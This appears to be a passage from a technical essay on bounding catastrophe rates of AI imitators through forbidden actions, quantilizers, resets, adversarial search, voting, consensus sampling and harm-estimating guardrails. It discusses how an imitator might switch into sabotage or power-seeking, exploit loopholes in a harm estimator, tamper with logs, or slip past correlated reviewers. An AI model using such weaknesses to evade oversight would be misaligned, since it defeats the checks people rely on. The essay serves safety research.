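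If the imitator's errors fall the way people's do, a developer can estimate its rate of fatal crashes from its rate of police-reported ones. About one police-reported crash in 170 is fatal. An imitator with the same mix of crashes and ten times the human rate of police-reported ones would have ten times the human rate of fatal ones, and a developer could learn this from a few million miles. But more than bad luck separates fatal crashes from ordinary ones. NHTSA attributes 30% of deaths in 2024 to crashes that involved a drunk driver and 29% to crashes that involved speeding. The errors in such crashes are linked because, for example, a drunk driver is drunk for the whole trip. An imitator trained on everybody's driving could copy this link, and if its own small steering errors look like a drunk driver's weaving, it may continue as a drunk driver would.

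*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) gave early evidence that imitation errors aren't spread evenly. Researchers at the self-driving company Waymo trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered well, but adding reinforcement learning cut failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%. Mistakes are most likely to hurt someone in hard scenes, so an imitator can have a low average error and still have a high crash rate.

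Collision rates from a simulator have to be converted to collisions per mile before they can be compared with human crash rates. An agent that collides in 1% of nine-second clips at 25 miles per hour has one collision every six miles, about 85,000 times the human rate of police-reported crashes. But a simulator may count every touch, including scrapes too minor to report, and researchers often choose clips because they are difficult. A fair comparison would use the same roads and the same severity threshold for both drivers, for example by replaying human driving in the same clips under the same collision rule.

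### Which disasters each argument fits

The argument about slips lining up doesn't apply to a disaster that takes only one slip at a bad moment, such as a fatal crash. The worst case is still far too pessimistic, because most departures from the demonstrator happen when nothing is at stake. Suppose an imitator differs from a human driver in 1% of ten-mile trips, one in a thousand of these differences causes a police-reported crash, and one in 170 of those crashes is fatal. Then f is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the imitator adds 6 × 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per trip, roughly half the human rate. The additive bound allows 90,000 times the human rate. A developer can estimate the two fractions from common crashes and near misses, provided the tests include the hard scenes.

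The hopeful argument is strongest for accidents that need several unrelated mistakes and no intention, such as a forgotten valve, a mistyped setting and an ignored alarm. The findings of Hägele and colleagues support it for such accidents. But one misread gauge can cause all three mistakes, so it is safer to multiply probabilities only for mistakes that share no cause.

For sabotage, fraud or an attempt to seize power, the evidence suggests that errors are more likely to be linked than independent. Independent slips contribute almost nothing to such disasters, so nearly all of the risk comes from switches to another pattern of behaviour, which researchers have produced in several kinds of model. Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that an imitator of humans would cause human extinction, most of which involve a subroutine that takes over the system to pursue its own goals. An imitator that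 has learned to portray many kinds of people could change character without such a subroutine. But it would still have roughly the skills of the people it copies, and most people who might wish to take over the world could not do it.

The experiments don't show how often an imitator trained only on recordings of people switches. In this case f is the fraction of departures that are harmful switches, multiplied by the fraction of those switches that succeed. If each fraction were one in a thousand, f would be 10⁻⁶, and a fleet running a billion episodes a year would cause about ten extra catastrophes a year.

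## Change the design when the bound is too weak

An imitation guarantee gives p ≤ q + fε, where p and q are the system's and the human's rates of catastrophe per episode, ε is the total variation distance per episode, and f is the fraction of the imitator's departures from human behavior that end in catastrophe. With ε = 0.01 and nothing known about f, the bound allows ten million catastrophes a year. A developer who can't shrink ε or measure f can still change what the system is able to do. A few such changes can push p below q, which better imitation can't do.

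### Forbid the action

Suppose the plant's engineers disconnect switch 38, the coolant dump, from the imitator's controls. The imitator then has zero probability of causing a disaster through that switch. Both the imitation error and the human rate disappear for that route, because the imitator can't copy the technician's rare misuse of the switch either.

Disabling switch 38 leaves every other route to catastrophe open. Suppose the imitator causes a catastrophe in 1% of its episodes, and 99 in 100 of those catastrophes go through the switch. Without the switch, p is 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 catastrophes a year. To get down to one a year, the list of forbidden actions must cover all but one in ten million of the catastrophes the imitator would cause. Even this calculation is optimistic, because an imitator that continues to act like a saboteur may open a valve when the switch does nothing.

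Forbidding an outcome avoids some of this. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a safety layer for an imitator of highway drivers. The layer counts an action as safe only if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards by braking hard or swerving, whatever the other cars did within their physical limits. It replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. In tests on drone recordings of real traffic, imitators without the layer crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of simulated drives, even when training penalized collisions. With the layer, the reported rate was 0.00. Two decimal places are too few to support a claim about rare events, so the assurance comes from the paper's safety proof, which assumes that the developer knows how fast other cars can accelerate and how the imitator's own car responds. The simulation also left out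 cars once they were behind the imitator.

Adding a safety layer after training can make imitation much worse than training with it. For example, a driving imitator may occasionally drift into a dangerous position but have learned to recover from it. A layer added later blocks the drift and sends the car onto the side strip instead. The imitator never visited the strip in training, so it hasn't learned how to leave and stays there for the rest of the drive. If the layer is present during training, the loss in imitation quality grows at most in proportion to the horizon T. If engineers add it afterwards, the loss can grow with T². With an error of 10⁻⁵ per step over 1,000 steps, the first bound is 0.02 times the largest cost of a single step, and the second is of order 10 times that cost.

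Both versions still avoid every collision that the layer covers, and their imitation quality was nearly the same in the experiment. The worst case matters for disasters that the layer doesn't cover. A layer added late can put the imitator in situations that don't appear in any recording or training run, where f is hardest to estimate.

Geiger and Straehle's layer checked only two quantities, acceleration along the road and across it. They say that dividing the actions into a grid, as they did, is practical only in such low-dimensional cases, and that planning for the worst case can make a car overcautious where human drivers strike a good balance.

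### Cap the likelihood ratio

A cap on the likelihood ratio replaces the fixed error with a factor, so that p ≤ factor × q. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* does this by construction, while also letting a system outperform the people it learns from. Start with a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans a person might choose. Rank the plans by some score, keep the best tenth of the distribution, and pick at random from what remains. Each surviving plan is now ten times as likely as before, and the others have probability zero. Summing over the catastrophic plans gives

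$$p\le kq$$

when the system keeps the best 1/k of the distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the cap for each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, puts it in terms of expected cost: keeping the best tenth costs at most ten times as much as relying on the trusted distribution.

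In the running example, a quantilizer with k = 10 has a catastrophe probability of at most 10⁻⁸ per episode, or ten catastrophes a year. Its reverse KL is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A system tuned by reinforcement learning under the same 2.3-nat limit could distribute that divergence quite differently, and the reverse KL inequality guarantees only that it causes a catastrophe in at most 13% of episodes.

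The factor of ten applies when the system chooses a whole plan once. If the system instead keeps the best tenth of the available actions at each of 1,000 steps, the factors multiply to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is vacuous. Keeping the combined factor at ten would let it discard only the worst 0.23% of the distribution at each step, which leaves little room for improvement. MIRI's announcement also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

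The bound also requires the true human distribution, and a developer usually has only a learned imitator. If that imitator has a catastrophe rate of 0.01, a quantilizer built on it can reach 0.1. A KL limit has the same problem, as an example from Cohen and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning shows. In a control-panel version of it, the technician never presses switch 38, while the imitator and the tuned system both press it with probability 0.005. The forward KL from technician to imitator is only 0.005, and the tuned system is identical to the imitator, but the reverse KL from the tuned system to the technician is infinite.

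Carey approximated quantilizers by training imitators on only the best-scoring recordings, which leaves less data to learn from. If the learner can represent the behaviour in the best tenth of n recordings, the Hellinger limit on p is ten times the limit for an imitator trained on all n. In the earlier example, training on the best 2,000 of the 20,000 recordings raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.1.

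Carey's experiments used a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed score. Systems that maximized the flawed score exploited it and did badly at the real task. Quantilizers beat them on all three tasks but did not consistently beat plain imitation. Only the strictest quantilizer, which kept the best 1%, did much better than imitation on the robot task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

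A stricter design caps the ratio at 1. It is the learner behind the "Preserving Unlikeliness" theorem, which takes the minimum over the leading models of the demonstrator. The theorem's enormous constants disappear if the learner trains on recordings made beforehand and stops safely instead of asking for help. While the true model is among the leading ones, no trajectory is likelier than it would be with the demonstrator, so

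$$p\le q+\frac{\beta}{w}$$

where β/w is the theorem's limit on the chance that the true model drops out of the leading group. Unlike in the theorem, a smaller β doesn't weaken the rest of the bound, so a developer can bring β/w down to 10⁻⁹.

A smaller β makes the learner stop more often, because it lets more models into the group and each one can lower the probability of an action. In a travel-agent simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the leading models after 1,000 steps assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one client recommendation. The best-supported model assigned it 22%, but the imitator made it on its own only 11% of the time. Stopping is also unsafe for some systems, such as an aircraft in flight.

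The same learner can serve as the base policy for reinforcement learning. As long as the true model stays in the group, a tuned system's reverse KL from the person is no larger than its reverse KL from this base policy. The developer can compute the KL from the base policy, and limiting it also limits the KL from the person. But Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to approximate this learner efficiently. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible first step, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind of model.

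### Shorten the stretch between resets

With an error of 10⁻⁵ per step, cutting an episode from 1,000 steps to 100 lowers the limit on p per episode from 0.01 to 0.001. But a fleet with the same amount of work then runs ten times as many episodes, so the yearly limit is still ten million, and shorter episodes help only if the reset interrupts something.

Suppose that at each step the imitator has a 10⁻⁵ probability of starting to sabotage the plant, and that it then needs 50 more steps to wreck it. In a 1,000-step episode, it succeeds if it starts during the first 950 steps, so p is about 0.0095. If a reset wipes its memory every 100 steps, it must start in the first half of one of the ten stretches, and p falls to about 0.005. With a reset every 50 steps, it never has time to finish, so the risk disappears. The benefit of resets is modest until the stretches are nearly as short as the sabotage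 plan.

The reset must also restore the plant. If the saboteur has silenced an alarm and it stays silent, the next stretch starts partway through the plan. It also starts in a situation that usually follows sabotage, so an accurate imitator may continue the sabotage. Many jobs don't allow a full reset. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients, since nobody can restart a relationship with a client.

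Human checks work differently, because a person can stop a plan that is under way. If an inspector reviews the work before it takes effect and catches 99% of disasters in progress, p falls from 0.01 to 10⁻⁴. Getting from ten million catastrophes a year to one would need an inspector who misses only one disaster in ten million. A one-minute check every 100 steps would occupy about 83,000 people full time, a sixth of the 500,000 people whose work the fleet does. Resets don't help with a disaster that takes a single step, and checks help only if someone approves each dangerous action in advance.

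### Go looking for the dangerous situations

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so the learner's error is largest in the situations where errors matter most. Suppose that a pressure spike comes once in a million episodes and the technician always handles it correctly. An engineer stages 10,000 spikes in a simulator and records what the technician does. With C = 100, the log-loss theorem limits the imitator's failure rate in a spike to 2C/10,000, or 0.02. Because spikes are rare, they add at most 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ to p, or 20 catastrophes a year. Getting the same limit from ordinary work would take ten billion recordings, or five million working years, compared with five working years for the staged recordings.

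This lowers only the error that comes from spikes, and it assumes that technicians act in the simulator as they would in the plant. An emergency that nobody staged contributes as much error as before.

A search might find those. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes a hypothetical oracle, such as a human reviewer, that can tell whether any transcript is catastrophic, including transcripts of invented situations. Before each real episode, the developer runs the system in every possible environment, adds any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a penalty, and starts the search again. This process ends, and the number of catastrophes it finds is at most the number of examples the learner needs to find a catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

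The search is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of observations. Even if the environment could show the system only two different observations at each of 1,000 steps, there would be about 10³⁰¹ sequences. Christiano therefore replaces the search with an adversary, a second system that plays the part of the environment and earns a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. If the adversary fails in some number of games in a row, the real episode begins.

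By the rule of three, if the adversary fails in all of 3,000 games, its success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If every catastrophic trajectory is also at least a million times as likely in these games as in deployment, p is below 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence. The argument fails if the adversary neglects even one route to catastrophe, and importance sampling has the same weakness.

Christiano expects that the approach can't work on its own. The reviewer may not recognise a catastrophe in the work of a more capable system, so the post proposes review by a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The model also assumes that some policy is safe whatever the environment does. A commenter pointed out that if the oracle judges by outcomes alone, an environment can display a disaster no matter what the system did, so the oracle has to judge the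 system's decisions.

Adversarial training stops improving the system once the adversary stops finding inputs that cause bad behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a generalization, training the system to lower an estimate of its probability of bad behaviour. That estimate can still fall, for example from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, even when no test finds a failure. But this training also favours any change that makes the estimate too low, so it needs a better estimator than a one-off test does.

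### Require copies to agree

Let three copies of the imitator vote, and act only on the choice of at least two. If each errs with probability p, independently, and all errors lead to the same catastrophe, the group's rate is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 3p^2$$

With p = 0.01, this is 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 300,000 catastrophes a year instead of ten million. Requiring all three to agree gives 10⁻⁶, or 1,000 a year. Either rule can also bring the probability of catastrophe below q, since even perfect imitators would rarely fail together if their errors were independent.

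But copies of one model tend to err together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. If the copies in the plant had that correlation because they shared one outcome 68% of the time and otherwise failed independently, two-out-of-three voting would lower p only from 0.01 to 0.0069. With a correlation of 1, voting would not lower p at all.

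Majority voting can also fail across different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested fifteen models, and their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a rule of acting only when all fifteen agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6%, but it would have given no answer whenever any model disagreed. If doing nothing is safe, letting any model veto an action therefore makes more sense for preventing catastrophes than a majority vote.

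The same correlation is a problem when one model reviews another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was stronger for models from the same company, so a copy of the imitator is a poor choice to review the imitator's work.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the models' probabilities instead of their votes. Suppose that at least s of k models are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it returns no output. The chance of a harmful output is at most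 R times the average chance for the s safest models.

Suppose s = 2, R = 10, and two models would each sabotage the plant with probability 10⁻⁹, while a third always would. In each round, the algorithm picks the third model a third of the time and accepts its plan with probability 3 × 10⁻⁹. The chance of sabotage is therefore 10⁻⁹ per round and at most 10⁻⁸ over ten rounds. Picking a model at random and using its plan would give a one in three chance of sabotage.

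If all three models were copies of the saboteur, the method would accept every plan they proposed. The method is also likely to return no answer often, because even harmless language models may put little probability on the same long outputs. If the average of the s lowest probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs, is 0.5, all ten rounds fail 0.1% of the time. If the sum is 0.01, they all fail 90% of the time. The guarantee covers one response to one prompt, so if an agent used the method separately at each of 1,000 steps, the factors in the guarantees for those steps would again multiply.

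### Reject actions that any plausible model calls dangerous

None of the changes so far covers a danger that nobody listed, staged or provoked. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates harm directly. It keeps a weighted list of theories about how the world works and what counts as harm, and updates the weights as data arrive. For each proposed action, it computes the probability of harm under each leading theory and rejects the action if the highest probability exceeds a threshold c.

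They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom, nobody knows which, is right. A majority could outvote that member, but the most pessimistic estimate on the committee is never lower than the correct one. If the true theory has a positive initial weight, and the list extends far enough down, the highest estimate is at least the true probability of harm at every step, except with some chance δ that developers can choose. Adding up T steps gives

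$$p\le Tc+\delta$$

The human rate doesn't appear in the bound, because the guardrail blocks a dangerous action even if the demonstrator would have taken it. For 1,000 steps, a threshold of 10⁻¹² limits the first term to 10⁻⁹. Hardly any action in a chemical plant would meet such a strict threshold under every theory on a long list.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and if a reward was too high, an explosion killed the agent and ended the episode. The guardrail rejected nearly everything when its list of theories was long, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while a short list led to few rejections and frequent deaths. With a list of intermediate length, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over the theories. When the threshold was 10% per action, even a guardrail that knew the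 true theory let the agent die often. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying, so the threshold has to fall as the episode gets longer.

The theory of a real plant would be far too large to search in this way at every step. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search and errors in the learned estimates among the open problems. They also ask how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimator. Another difficulty is that "harm occurred" and "the log recorded harm" predict the same data until somebody tampers with the log. A long enough list of theories keeps both, and the guardrail can avoid tampering if the first theory counts it as harm.

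The table matches each weakness to a change, with its effect when all the conditions hold.

| Weakness | Change | Effect in the examples | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known action is lethal | Forbid it | That route's share of p becomes 0 | Another route is open |
| The system must outperform people without a large rise in risk | Quantilizer that keeps the best tenth of plans | p ≤ 10⁻⁸ | The trusted distribution is itself a learned imitator |
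| The fixed error is far larger than q, and stopping is safe | Minimum over leading models | p ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁹ with β/w = 10⁻⁹ | The true model isn't on the list, or the system stops constantly |
| A harmful plan takes many steps | Full reset every 50 steps | 0.0095 falls to 0 | Traces of the plan survive the reset |
| A known emergency is missing from the recordings | Stage 10,000 examples | At most 2 × 10⁻⁸ from that emergency | Other emergencies |
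| Nobody knows which situations provoke a disaster | Adversary that searches for them | p ≤ 10⁻⁹ after 3,000 clean games | The adversary neglects a route |
| Some models may be bad, but their faults are independent | Two-out-of-three vote | 0.01 falls to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Shared training links the errors |
| The human rate is itself too high | Reject actions by estimated harm | p ≤ 10⁻⁹ + δ with a threshold of 10⁻¹² | Nearly every action is rejected |
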